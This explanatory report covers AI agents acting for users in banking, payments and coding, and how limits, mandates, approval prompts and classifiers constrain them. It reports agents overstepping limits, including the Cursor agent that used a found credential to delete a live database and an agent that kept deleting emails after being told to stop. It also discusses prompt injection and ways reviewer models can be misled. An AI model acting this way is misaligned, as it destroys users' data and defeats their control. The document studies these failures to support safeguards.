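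Under Regulation E, a bank must investigate when a customer reports an unauthorised transfer. It normally has ten business days, or 45 days if it provisionally returns the money. Citi still has this duty even if it refuses to examine an agent's authority. Wells Fargo may also be demanding too much when it asks for proof, because Regulation E requires a customer only to notify the bank that a helper's authority has ended.

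Regulation E doesn't cover business accounts or wire transfers. Citi warns that the bank receiving a wire may rely on the account number even if the name doesn't match, and that the transfer may then be final. The customer might still recover the money from the recipient or make a claim against the agent provider, but her bank would have little obligation to repay her.

Bank of America is working with agent developers on rules for dividing such losses. The National Law Review reports that regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions and acknowledged that the law on authorisation and liability may need clarification.

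### Protecting customers and keeping cheap deposits

The banks have a good security argument. An agent provider that stores thousands of banking passwords is an attractive target, and a single theft could expose accounts at many banks. Those banks might then have to refund customers for losses they could not have prevented. Banks made the same argument against budgeting apps years ago, and added that a small company might not have the money to compensate customers after a breach.

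Customers also stood to lose services in that earlier dispute. An app called Cushion logged in to users' accounts and contested their bank fees, winning almost a million dollars in refunds. One large bank threatened to block the app and urged it to use an approved go-between, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan's Clampdown on Data Puts Silicon Valley Apps on Alert*. Cushion's founder feared that the app couldn't contest fees through the go-between. A bank that designs the only permitted connection can leave out functions that cost it money, even if they would be safe.

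The technology investor David Sacks accepts read-only access as a sensible first step but thinks banks should move towards supporting agents that customers direct. He points to American Express, whose connection to Muse lets users limit and withdraw the agent's access. Sacks also argues that sharing a password may break a bank's terms but isn't a cyberattack.

Banks also profit when customers leave money in accounts that earn almost nothing. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment company Apollo, has warned that agents could automatically move household money from current accounts paying about 0.1% to alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%. On 10,000 dollars, a customer would earn 330 to 500 dollars a year instead of 10. Banks use these deposits to fund loans, so if agents began moving them, banks would have to pay more interest to keep them or borrow elsewhere.

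The National Law Review cites an estimate that the cost could be $47 billion a year. If all of that were extra interest at Slok's rates, roughly $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion of deposits would have to move. Moving that much money could also make loans more expensive, although savers would earn more. The estimate assumes that many people would trust an agent with their savings, and the small numbers at Schwab suggest that few have done so yet.

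Banks faced a similar challenge in the late 1970s, when money market funds attracted savers by paying market interest rates while the law capped what banks could pay. Open Banker's *Who Does the Agent Work For?* recounts how the banks secured a change in the law and began offering competing accounts. JPMorgan is now testing Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves money to earn more interest. A bank can secure its own tool more easily, but it also decides which accounts the tool considers.

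An agent with read-only access can still threaten a bank's deposits by finding a better rate and telling the customer, who can then move the money by hand. But many customers won't bother, so blocking agents from making transfers preserves the income that banks earn from customers' inaction. The banks' security case would be more convincing if they offered a safe way for agents to move money between accounts in the customer's own name, including accounts at other banks. An attacker would gain little from such transfers if the bank verified who owned the receiving account.

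### The unfinished open banking rule

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010, gives consumers a right to their financial data. In October 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule to implement it. The rule would have required banks to share data with third parties that customers authorised, through a dedicated connection and free of charge. Banking groups sued the day the rule was issued, and a federal court in Kentucky stopped the bureau from enforcing it. The first deadline for the largest banks, 1 April 2026, passed without effect.

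The bureau is now rewriting the rule. In August 2026 it sent a proposal to the White House office that reviews regulations, but it had not published a final rule by early November. It has to decide who may act as a customer's representative and whether banks may charge for access. Dodd-Frank's definition of a consumer includes an "agent" acting for an individual. Congress used the word in its older legal sense, meaning a person or company with authority to represent someone else, so Meta might qualify more easily than the Muse software itself.

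JPMorgan has already begun charging for data. In September 2025, JPMorganChase and Plaid announced a new agreement that included prices. The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase reaches paid data access agreements with aggregators* reports that three other data companies, Yodlee, Morningstar and Akoya, also made deals. Fees could encourage banks to build better connections for agents, but they could also favour companies like Meta, which can afford them more easily than small competitors.

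A revived rule would not settle whether banks must let agents make payments. The 2024 version covered information, including the account details needed to set up a payment, but didn't require banks to accept payment orders from an agent inside an account. A bank could comply fully and still prevent an agent from paying the builder.

### The British and EU alternative

Britain and the European Union regulate payments initiated by third parties as well as access to data. A company licensed as a payment initiation provider may send a payment order to a customer's bank with the customer's consent. The bank can refuse access only for objective reasons connected with fraud or unauthorised use, so it couldn't refuse because it was losing deposits. An agent provider could seek such a licence or work through a company that has one. If the licensed company causes an unauthorised payment, the bank refunds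 the customer and then recovers the money from that company.

Refund rules are also somewhat stronger than in the United States. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and a record that the correct password was used doesn't by itself prove that the customer consented. A customer can still bear the full loss if she was grossly negligent, which a bank might allege if she gave her password to an unlicensed agent. EU rules generally require customers to approve the amount and recipient of each online payment, with some exceptions. The customer in the example might therefore have noticed that the money was going to the wrong Daniel Reed before it left her account. If she had approved the payment, the bank would only have had to make reasonable efforts to recover the money. A check of the recipient's name would not have caught the mistake, because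 the names matched.

Britain's largest banks must also support "sweeping", in which a licensed company moves money between a customer's own accounts under a standing permission. The customer sets limits on the payments and can cancel the permission at any time. A savings app can use sweeping to move spare cash to a higher-interest account at another bank.

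## Signed permission to spend: the Agent Payments Protocol

Online card payments rely on a person pressing "buy", which the shop, the bank and the card network all treat as consent to buy particular goods at a particular price. When an agent places the order, the shop still receives a card number and a basket, but neither shows what the user asked for or whether the agent kept to it.

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is a set of technical rules meant to supply that missing evidence. It relies on mandates, digitally signed records of what a user has allowed an agent to buy and on what conditions. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, which replace passwords. FIDO Alliance (2026) announced in April that it would draw on AP2 in writing standards for purchases by agents. Along with the donation, Google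 released version 0.2, which lets an agent pay while the user is away.

### Checkout Mandates and Payment Mandates

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the agent shows it to the shop. The Payment Mandate covers how the agent may pay, and the agent shows it to the companies that handle the money. This split limits what each company learns. For instance, the company that holds the user's card details sees the shop and the total but not the products.

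Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent has not yet found, while a closed mandate authorises one exact basket or payment. Older accounts use other names. *Agent Payments Protocol* (Mehrotra, 2025) describes a Cart Mandate for a basket the user approves in person and an Intent Mandate for conditions the user approves in advance.

Besides the agent and the shop, AP2 involves a wallet that holds the user's card details, a processor that handles the shop's card payments, and an approval screen. The approval screen, which AP2 calls a "trusted surface", must run on ordinary software with no AI model. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, so the design treats every AI model as a potential attacker. The agent may draft the mandates that a user approves, but it can't access the secret key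 used to sign them.

### Buying shoes with the user present

Suppose a user wants a certain running shoe for less than 120 dollars by Friday and is willing to approve the order herself. The steps below follow AP2's *Flow Examples*.

The agent fills a basket at a shop. The shop signs a record of the basket, including the total of 112 dollars, which commits it to selling the shoes at that price. The agent then queries the wallet for available cards and picks one.

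Next, the agent drafts both mandates and passes them to the approval screen. The user sees the shoes, the shop, the total and the card, and confirms with a face scan. The approval screen then signs both mandates with the user's secret key. Each mandate contains a hash, a short code computed from the basket's contents. The hash changes if anyone alters an item or a price, so an attacker can't attach the user's approval to a different order.

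The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the wallet, which verifies it and releases a payment credential limited to this purchase. The agent forwards that credential and the Checkout Mandate to the shop. The shop checks that the user approved the basket it is about to sell, and the processor checks that the payment is for the same basket. Once the payment goes through, the shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

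AP2 adds fairly little to this version of the purchase. According to the specification, an ordinary checkout can often replace these steps, because the user sees the total and approves it anyway.

### Buying the same shoes with the user absent

Now suppose the shoes cost 140 dollars on Tuesday, and the user wants the agent to buy them if the price falls. The agent must first tell her how it has understood her request. If she agrees, she signs two open mandates on the approval screen. The open Checkout Mandate lists the acceptable products by catalogue number and the acceptable shops. The open Payment Mandate sets a maximum amount, a payment deadline and the card to use. Both contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them couldn't use them without the matching secret key.

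On Thursday the price drops to 112 dollars. The agent fills a basket, the shop signs it, and the agent signs the closed mandates with its own key without contacting the user. It sends each closed mandate with the open one that permits it. The wallet checks the payment against the limits on amount, date, card and shop. The shop checks the products and confirms that it is on the user's list. If the shop can't determine whether the basket meets a limit, it can return an error so that the user has to approve the order herself.

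| Document | Who signs it, user present | Who signs it, user absent | Who verifies it | Who may be able to produce it in a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | Nobody, as none is needed | The user, on Tuesday | The shop | The agent, the shop |
| Open Payment Mandate | Nobody, as none is needed | The user, on Tuesday | The wallet, the processor, sometimes the card network | The agent, the wallet, the card network, the processor |
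| Closed Checkout Mandate, with the shop's signed basket | The user | The agent, on Thursday | The shop | The agent, the shop |
| Closed Payment Mandate | The user | The agent, on Thursday | The wallet, the processor, sometimes the card network | The agent, the wallet, the card network, the processor |
| Receipts | The shop and the processor | The shop and the processor | Whoever investigates a dispute | The companies that hold the matching mandates |

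### What the mandates can prove

To settle a dispute, an investigator recomputes the hash of the basket, compares it with the hash in both mandates and checks that the receipts refer to those mandates. Suppose the user complains that the agent paid 139 dollars. If the open Payment Mandate allows up to 150, she signed a higher limit than she remembers. If it allows less than 120, the wallet and the processor failed to enforce the limit.

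The investigator can do this only if the companies have kept the documents. AP2 doesn't specify how long they must keep them, how a bank can obtain them or how the dispute should proceed. A bank that holds the Payment Mandate has no automated way to request the matching Checkout Mandate from the shop, although the specification suggests how such a request could work.

AP2 also permits two ways to sign for the user's approval. The user can authorise any agent with a digital credential from an issuer that shops and wallets trust, such as her bank. Alternatively, the agent provider can sign for her with its own key after she has approved the purchase on its screen. The provider must prevent the agent from accessing that key, but a shop or wallet has to trust the provider's claim that the user agreed. If she later denies agreeing, the main evidence comes from the provider whose agent she is complaining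 about.

The choice between the two also affects competition. Shops and wallets that rely on the agent provider's signature have to decide which providers to trust, and this favours large companies. A user with her own credential could authorise a little-known agent, or one she runs at home, without the shop needing to know who made it. AP2 also lets one company fill several or all of the roles. Google, for example, could supply the agent, the approval screen and the wallet.

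### What a valid mandate leaves out

A valid mandate shows that the user approved certain words and numbers, but not that the agent understood her. In the shoe example, if she needs the shoes for a race on Saturday, "by Friday" means that they must arrive by Friday. But AP2's standard date limit applies to the payment, and its *Checkout Mandate* defines only two limits on the order, the permitted shops and products. An agent could therefore pay on Thursday for delivery the following Tuesday and still pass every check.

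AP2's documentation gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than 1,000 dollars. The price limit is easy to enforce, but "near the main stage" fits neither of the standard limits on an order, unless the agent can list every acceptable seat in advance. Developers may define new kinds of limit, but a shop must reject a mandate containing one it doesn't recognise. A user with unusual requirements therefore has to leave them out, find a shop that supports them or approve the order personally.

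AP2's documentation is inconsistent about how to write a price limit. The protocol defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, so "under 120 dollars" becomes 11,999, but one example uses 100.50 for the same entry, apparently meaning dollars. A program that read 11,999 as dollars would let the agent spend almost 12,000 dollars. Mistakes like this are common in early standards and easy to correct, but a company using version 0.2 needs to test for them.

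The limits are most useful against prompt injection. A malicious web page might cause the agent to recommend a poor shoe at an inflated price, and the user might approve the purchase. The agent still couldn't spend more than the maximum or pay a shop that isn't on the list.

A hijacked agent could still spend more than one order's limit by placing two orders. If the list includes two shops, it might buy the shoes at both, for a total of 224 dollars. AP2 prohibits this and expects ordinary software on the agent's side to prevent it. The wallet, the card network and the processor may reject the second order but don't have to. Requiring the wallet to reject it would be safer, because the wallet receives both requests and has no AI model that a web page could mislead, unless its provider adds one.

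### An old permission and today's instruction

Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than 30 dollars but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. Weeks earlier, the user had connected the agent to her shop account through OAuth, a common system that gives a program its own access to an account without the password. That access still permits purchases. The shop accepts the order because the login is valid, while the instruction not to buy remains with the agent provider.

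The shop can show that the order came through the user's account, the payment service can show the charge, and the agent provider can show the instruction. Even if these records are all accurate, nothing links the charge to the task. Luitel proposes giving each task its own reference number and signed limits, which would be sent with every request. The shop would check the limits at checkout and refuse an order that exceeded them, even if the account access was still valid.

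AP2 can do much of this. If the shop demanded a Checkout Mandate, the purchase would fail because the agent would have none for the shirt. The shop must refuse to complete an order without one when both it and the agent's platform support AP2 as an extension to the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which handles the rest of the order. If either doesn't support the extension, an old login may be enough.

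An open mandate can remain valid after the user has changed her mind. Suppose she signs the mandates for the shoes on Tuesday, finds a pair in a local shop on Wednesday and tells the agent to stop looking. If the agent misses the message and buys the shoes on Thursday, before the mandates expire, the purchase will still pass the wallet's and the seller's checks, because AP2 doesn't require either of them to confirm that she still wants the shoes.

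AP2 recommends that mandates last no longer than the task needs and that agent providers give users a way to manage active mandates. The mandates in its examples last one hour. But a mandate to buy something when its price falls may have to last for days or weeks, and the longer it lasts, the more likely the user is to change her mind. A cancellation service that wallets had to check before every payment would deal with this, but purchases would then depend on one more system working.

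Poppy, the login standard from Meta and Sierra, also builds on OAuth, according to The Paypers. It has a similar weakness. Its read-only setting would have prevented the shirt order, but a user who had let an agent make changes last month to correct a delivery address would have to remember to withdraw that permission before asking it only to search.

US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026. It would require agents authorised to act for users to keep real-time records of their actions, and direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop standards for verifying a user's authority. Luitel points out that the bill doesn't expressly require evidence that connects the records of different companies. NIST's first draft plan, from February, covered only agents inside organisations. NIST has since decided to consider consumers' agents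 too, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

### The Agentic Commerce Protocol and Instant Checkout

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released a different standard, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, in September 2025. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) announced Instant Checkout, which used the protocol to let American users buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT. Stripe provided the checkout and said that more than a million shops using Shopify would follow. The user confirmed each order in the chat, on a screen OpenAI controlled, and the shop accepted the order and took payment through its own payment company.

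OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout in March 2026. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) explained that the first version had not been flexible enough and that shops would use their own checkouts instead. ChatGPT still uses the Agentic Commerce Protocol, but now mainly to supply product information and promotions from retailers such as Target and Best Buy.

Low sales were probably a bigger reason. Shoppers browsed in ChatGPT but completed their orders elsewhere, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI's big ChatGPT Instant Checkout plan just changed*. Walmart executive Daniel Danker said shoppers were a third as likely to buy inside ChatGPT as when they were sent to Walmart's website, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). PPC Land describes the figure as one of the first such results from a major retailer. The two groups may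 have been looking at different products, since this wasn't a controlled experiment.

According to Fortune (2026), shops also thought OpenAI's fee of 4% of each sale was too high. On a $112 pair of shoes, it came to $4.48. A shop might accept such a fee for customers it wouldn't otherwise reach, but not for a checkout that sells less than its own website.

We can't learn much from these results about whether people would let an agent buy things unattended, because the user approved every order. Signed mandates wouldn't have fixed the problem, since they give a shop better evidence of consent but don't make people want to shop in a chat window.

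OpenAI returned to payments on 13 November with ChatGPT Wallet, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), every purchase requires a security check. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then confirms with a face or fingerprint scan. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* explains that the card network issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one. OpenAI also keeps a record of each approval. This resembles AP2 with the user present, but shops can accept the substitute number through their existing checkouts.

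### Verifiable Intent and who bears the loss

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google and has also given it to the FIDO Alliance. It complements AP2 more than it competes with it. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, explains that AP2 standardises how a user sets and communicates limits, while Verifiable Intent standardises the evidence of what the user approved. Verifiable Intent ties the user's identity to a cryptographic key, records the limits and shows each company only the parts it needs. Because it also works without AP2, a bank could receive the same kind of evidence from agents that use different protocols.

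Mastercard says the resulting record will help the parties resolve disputes quickly and fairly. The record provides better evidence but no rule for who should pay. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which identifies an agent to a shop, doesn't provide one either.

| System | Who controls the payment | What the user approves | Who bears a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The wallet, which releases the payment credential after checking the mandate | The final basket, or limits in advance | AP2 leaves this to card rules and the law |
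| Agentic Commerce Protocol, as used in Instant Checkout | The shop, through its own payment company | Each order | Ordinary card rules apply |
| Verifiable Intent | The bank that issued the card and the card network | The purchase, or limits in advance | Verifiable Intent supplies evidence but no rule |
| ChatGPT Wallet | The bank and the card network, through OpenAI's wallet | Each purchase | Existing card protections cover eligible disputes |

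Suresh, who leads work on agent purchases at the payment processor Worldpay, says in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that the card networks have left the question of liability largely undecided. TinyFish, which makes software for web agents, reports that Visa requires cardholders to acknowledge their responsibility for an agent's purchases, and that neither Visa nor Mastercard has a dispute category for an agent's mistakes. A customer whose agent misunderstood her would have to describe the problem as something else, such as a defective product or a purchase she didn't authorise.

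A mandate could make the second description harder to defend. American law limits a credit card customer's liability for unauthorised use to 50 dollars, but use by someone who appears to have the customer's authority doesn't count as unauthorised. If the shoes arrive on Tuesday instead of Friday, the shop can produce a mandate that permits exactly that order. The customer can return the shoes if the shop's policy allows it, or complain to the agent provider. In this case the mandate mainly protects the shop. It protects the customer if the shop charges too much or sends a different product, because the shop has also signed the basket.

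Mehrotra, writing for PayPal, says AP2 ties accountability to the user, the shop or the card's issuer, and not to the agent. Excluding the agent itself is sensible, since it has no money. But the list also omits the agent provider, which wrote the harness and may have chosen the model. If the provider's agent drafts a misleading mandate, the customer or the shop may bear the loss even though both behaved reasonably. Agent providers could use their terms to accept responsibility for such mistakes, up to the price of the purchase. They are better placed than customers to reduce errors, and they could spread the cost over many users.

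### How much agents buy without approval

There appears to be no public count of purchases made with AP2. Its sample programs simulate the payment companies, so developers can try the protocol without moving real money. AP2's documentation directs shops to UCP if they want to sell inside Gemini or Google's AI search, and suggests adding AP2 if they plan to accept purchases made while the user is absent. It describes such purchases as a near-future use.

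Consumer products with published figures or terms still require users to approve purchases. Muse, which has the largest reported use, requires approval for every purchase. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, but only American Pro subscribers can use its wallet, through personal agents that OpenAI calls dots. OpenAI expects that users will eventually approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, product type or time.

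Most known purchases without approval at checkout are trials. In November Mastercard and Antom, a payments company owned by Ant International, announced that an agent had used Verifiable Intent to buy a cup of coffee on instructions the customer had given in advance. In a separate pilot in Singapore, an agent bought digital services within limits set by a business, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments*. Neither trial shows how often agents misunderstand customers or how disputes end. Agents that pay in cryptocurrency, for instance through the x402 protocol, already make some purchases without asking anyone.

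## Approval prompts in coding agents

A coding agent may run dozens or hundreds of commands in one task. A programmer who approved each one would have little time for anything else, whereas a person buying boots through Muse approves a single total. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both began offering a second AI model that answers most approval requests for the user, and Anthropic made it the default.

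### When Claude Code and Codex ask

Both agents distinguish between reading files, changing files, running shell commands and using the network. A shell command is a typed instruction to the operating system that can do almost anything the user could do, including deleting files. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* compares Claude Code's six permission modes.

| Mode | What Claude Code does without asking |
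|---|---|
| Manual | Reads files |
| Accept edits | Also edits files in the project folder and runs common file commands |
| Plan | Reads and explores, but edits nothing until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Takes most actions, after a second model has checked the riskier ones |
| Don't ask | Takes only actions the user approved in advance, and refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Takes nearly any action, with no check |

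In auto mode, Claude Code first applies any rules the user or an employer has written, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. It then lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, with a few exceptions. Most other actions go to a classifier, a separate AI model that allows or blocks each one. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists what the classifier blocks by default, including mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to live systems and sending sensitive data to outsiders. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

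The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed commands, but not Claude's explanations or the web pages Claude has read. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this is so that a persuasive but wrong explanation can't affect the classifier's decision and hidden instructions on a web page don't reach it.

Codex relies more on a sandbox, a restricted workspace whose limits the operating system enforces. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can by default edit files and run commands in the project folder but has no network access. It asks for approval before going beyond these limits, for instance to download something. Users can make it ask before any command that isn't on a list of safe ones. They can also turn off the prompts but keep the sandbox, or turn off both.

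*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how sandboxing and automatic review reduce approval prompts, using 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of Codex. The agent took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, where it needed no approval. A reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask a person after the other three. With manual approval, people would have had to answer all 720 requests. The sandbox avoided far more approval requests than the reviewing model did.

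### Who sets the default

Anthropic decides which mode Claude Code starts in. It was Manual until 14 August 2026, when Anthropic switched new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans to auto. Anthropic has since done the same for interactive sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that use its settings for US health-privacy law. Users who had already chosen a mode kept it, though Claude Code could show them a one-time prompt offering to change it.

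A user can pick another mode for one session or for all of them. An employer's settings override the user's saved default, but if the employer makes Manual the starting mode, staff can still switch to auto mode unless the employer disables it. A settings file inside a project can't turn on auto or bypass mode, which protects people who download someone else's code. Anthropic can also disable auto mode from its own servers, and sessions then start in Manual.

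Codex sends approval requests to the user unless someone selects the reviewing model. Employers can restrict this choice. *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (2026), a blogger's guide, gives the example of a company that forbids full access and prevents developers from turning off prompts.

### How often people approve

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions with Claude Code and the company's API. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used automatic approval for every action in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with 750 sessions or more. Manual approval was the default, so these users had changed the setting. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners. Many seem to have switched from approving steps in advance to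 watching for problems. But people who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start.

Claude Code users approved 97% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Other behaviour suggests that users want to avoid the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without asking. Five per cent allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

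Independent surveys are smaller but have similar findings. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and three read prompts carefully.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). They asked about seven types of agent action, from reading secret files to using the internet, and 64% of respondents said they often approved at least one type without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did so, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't, even after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.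 The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that people weigh the risk of an action, whether it fits the task and where the agent is running. They advise against software that treats repeated approval as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired.

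### How well people review

Measuring how well people review approval prompts requires knowing which requests they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). About 17% of testers refused the command when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

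Auto mode missed 116 of the commands. The testers had refused only six of those, so a second check by equally inattentive people would have caught very few of them.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so 13.6% probably understates how often developers protect their own systems. The decline during a session fits approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with repeated prompts, though boredom in a paid test could also explain it.

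Anthropic also studied real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how risky their work was.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran a comparable experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, including emails, a trip to the airport and some purchases. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group reviewed every action. A second reviewed only the ten that a model referred to them, including all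 seven unrequested ones. A third began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, which were spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | A model refers some | The user's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
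| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The rules did worst because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came back to them. "Allow" rules accounted for only 15 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. It is unclear why these participants approved more than the others. Yan also added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is weaker than a fully randomised one.

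People in Yan's study who were asked to approve each action refused 60% of the unrequested ones, while Anthropic's testers refused a far smaller share of dangerous commands. Yan's participants had only 18 decisions to make, and the prompts described in plain language what would happen. Most approval prompts in existing products instead show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of the field. Claude Code's users also seem to pay more attention when they have something meaningful to judge. They reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests for single actions.

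### Fifty prompts or one budget

Suppose a developer asks an agent to test a new version of an online shop, and 50 of the agent's actions would need approval. Ten would rent test servers at $8 each, but the developer wants to spend at most $50 in total. One would delete the live customer database, and another would delete a folder of old design drafts that the developer wants to keep. The other 38 are harmless.

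In Yan's figures, people who approved everything spent about 8 seconds on each action. If those with rules took just as long over each prompt, they spent the remaining 43 seconds or so setting four rules, or about 11 seconds each. At these rates, the developer could spend nearly seven minutes answering 50 prompts, or about 43 seconds setting a budget and forbidding the agent to delete live data, send customer data outside the company or change passwords.

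| | Fifty prompts | A $50 budget and three forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | About 400 seconds, in 50 interruptions | About 44 seconds, before the work starts |
| Ten servers costing $80 | Each looks cheap, so the developer must keep a running total | The budget stops the seventh server, after $48 |
| The live database | The developer can save it by reading that prompt properly | The rule saves it, if the software recognises the command |
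| The design drafts | The developer can save them by reading that prompt properly | The agent deletes them, because this costs nothing and no rule forbids it |

A developer as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would have about a one-in-six chance of saving the database if the request came early, and one in twenty if it came after 50 others. The budget doesn't depend on anyone paying attention. In simulations for *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a limit on total spending always stopped overspending that checks on individual payments always missed.

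The list of forbidden actions is less dependable than the budget, because software has to work out what each command does. Yan built a program that sorts an agent's tools into categories such as spending and deleting, then simulated a ban on each category. The bans missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Withholding the password to the live database would be safer than relying on a rule about the database.

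The developer could also require a prompt for any other deletion. In this example, that adds about 8 seconds and might save the drafts, provided the prompt names the folder in plain words.

### The deleted database

PocketOS supplies software to car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and backups with a single command, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Cursor was doing a routine task in a test environment when a credential didn't work, so it searched for another and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that credential to manage web addresses, but it also gave full permission to delete data at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

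Railway carried out the agent's deletion command without asking for confirmation. Jer Crane, founder of the company that lost the data, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that Railway kept the backups in the same storage volume as the data, so the latest copy he could restore was three months old. Railway later recovered the data, according to *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* in Tom's Hardware.

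The task did not require any change to the live database, but the credential allowed it. An approval prompt before the command could have saved the data if someone had read it closely. The command included the word "volumeDelete" and an identification number, but nothing to show that the volume held customers' records. A credential limited to web addresses would have prevented the loss without relying on anyone to notice the danger.

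Railway's website already had a better safeguard. Abdelwahab, writing for the company, explains that deletions made there take effect after 48 hours and that customers can cancel them before then. The API, which agents use, deleted data immediately. Another customer had lost a database through the same API command on 13 April, and a Railway employee confirmed in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the delay applied only to the website. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the delay to the API.

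### The deleted emails

The second loss involved OpenClaw. Yan recounts that a safety researcher at Meta told her agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued when she told it to stop.

She had given the agent access that let it delete email, and her instruction to ask first was only a message in the conversation. Anthropic explains in the Claude Code documentation that the program enforces permission rules, while a written instruction only influences what the model tries to do. The harness also shortens conversations that get too long, and the shortened version may leave out a limit that the user set at the beginning. Anthropic therefore recommends that anyone who needs a firm guarantee set a rule forbidding the action.

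A real approval prompt would very probably have helped here. If the harness had required approval for deletions, it would have held the first one until she answered, regardless of what the model remembered. "Delete these emails?" is also much easier to judge than the command in the PocketOS case.

### Should agents ask less often?

Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent prompts make people less safe, because users get frustrated and turn off the sandbox, write very broad permissions or approve commands they don't understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which collected 290 reports of agents harming files, provides some evidence for this. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that didn't make the effect clear. The reports can't show how often either leads to harm, since they leave out sessions in which nothing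 went wrong.

Fewer prompts also save time. Anthropic found that auto mode users at its business customers completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). However, the most productive developers may have been the first to adopt auto mode.

The main reason to keep some prompts is that the classifier sometimes misjudges consent. In an earlier test, Anthropic gave it 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted, and it let 17% of them through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a piece of work as permission to overwrite its history. Only the user knows what the request meant, so asking them is more useful here than relying on a second model's guess.

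Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which OpenAI's reviewing model could be misled, and they warn that it may not stop an agent that deliberately hides its intentions. The model also never reviews what the agent does inside the sandbox.

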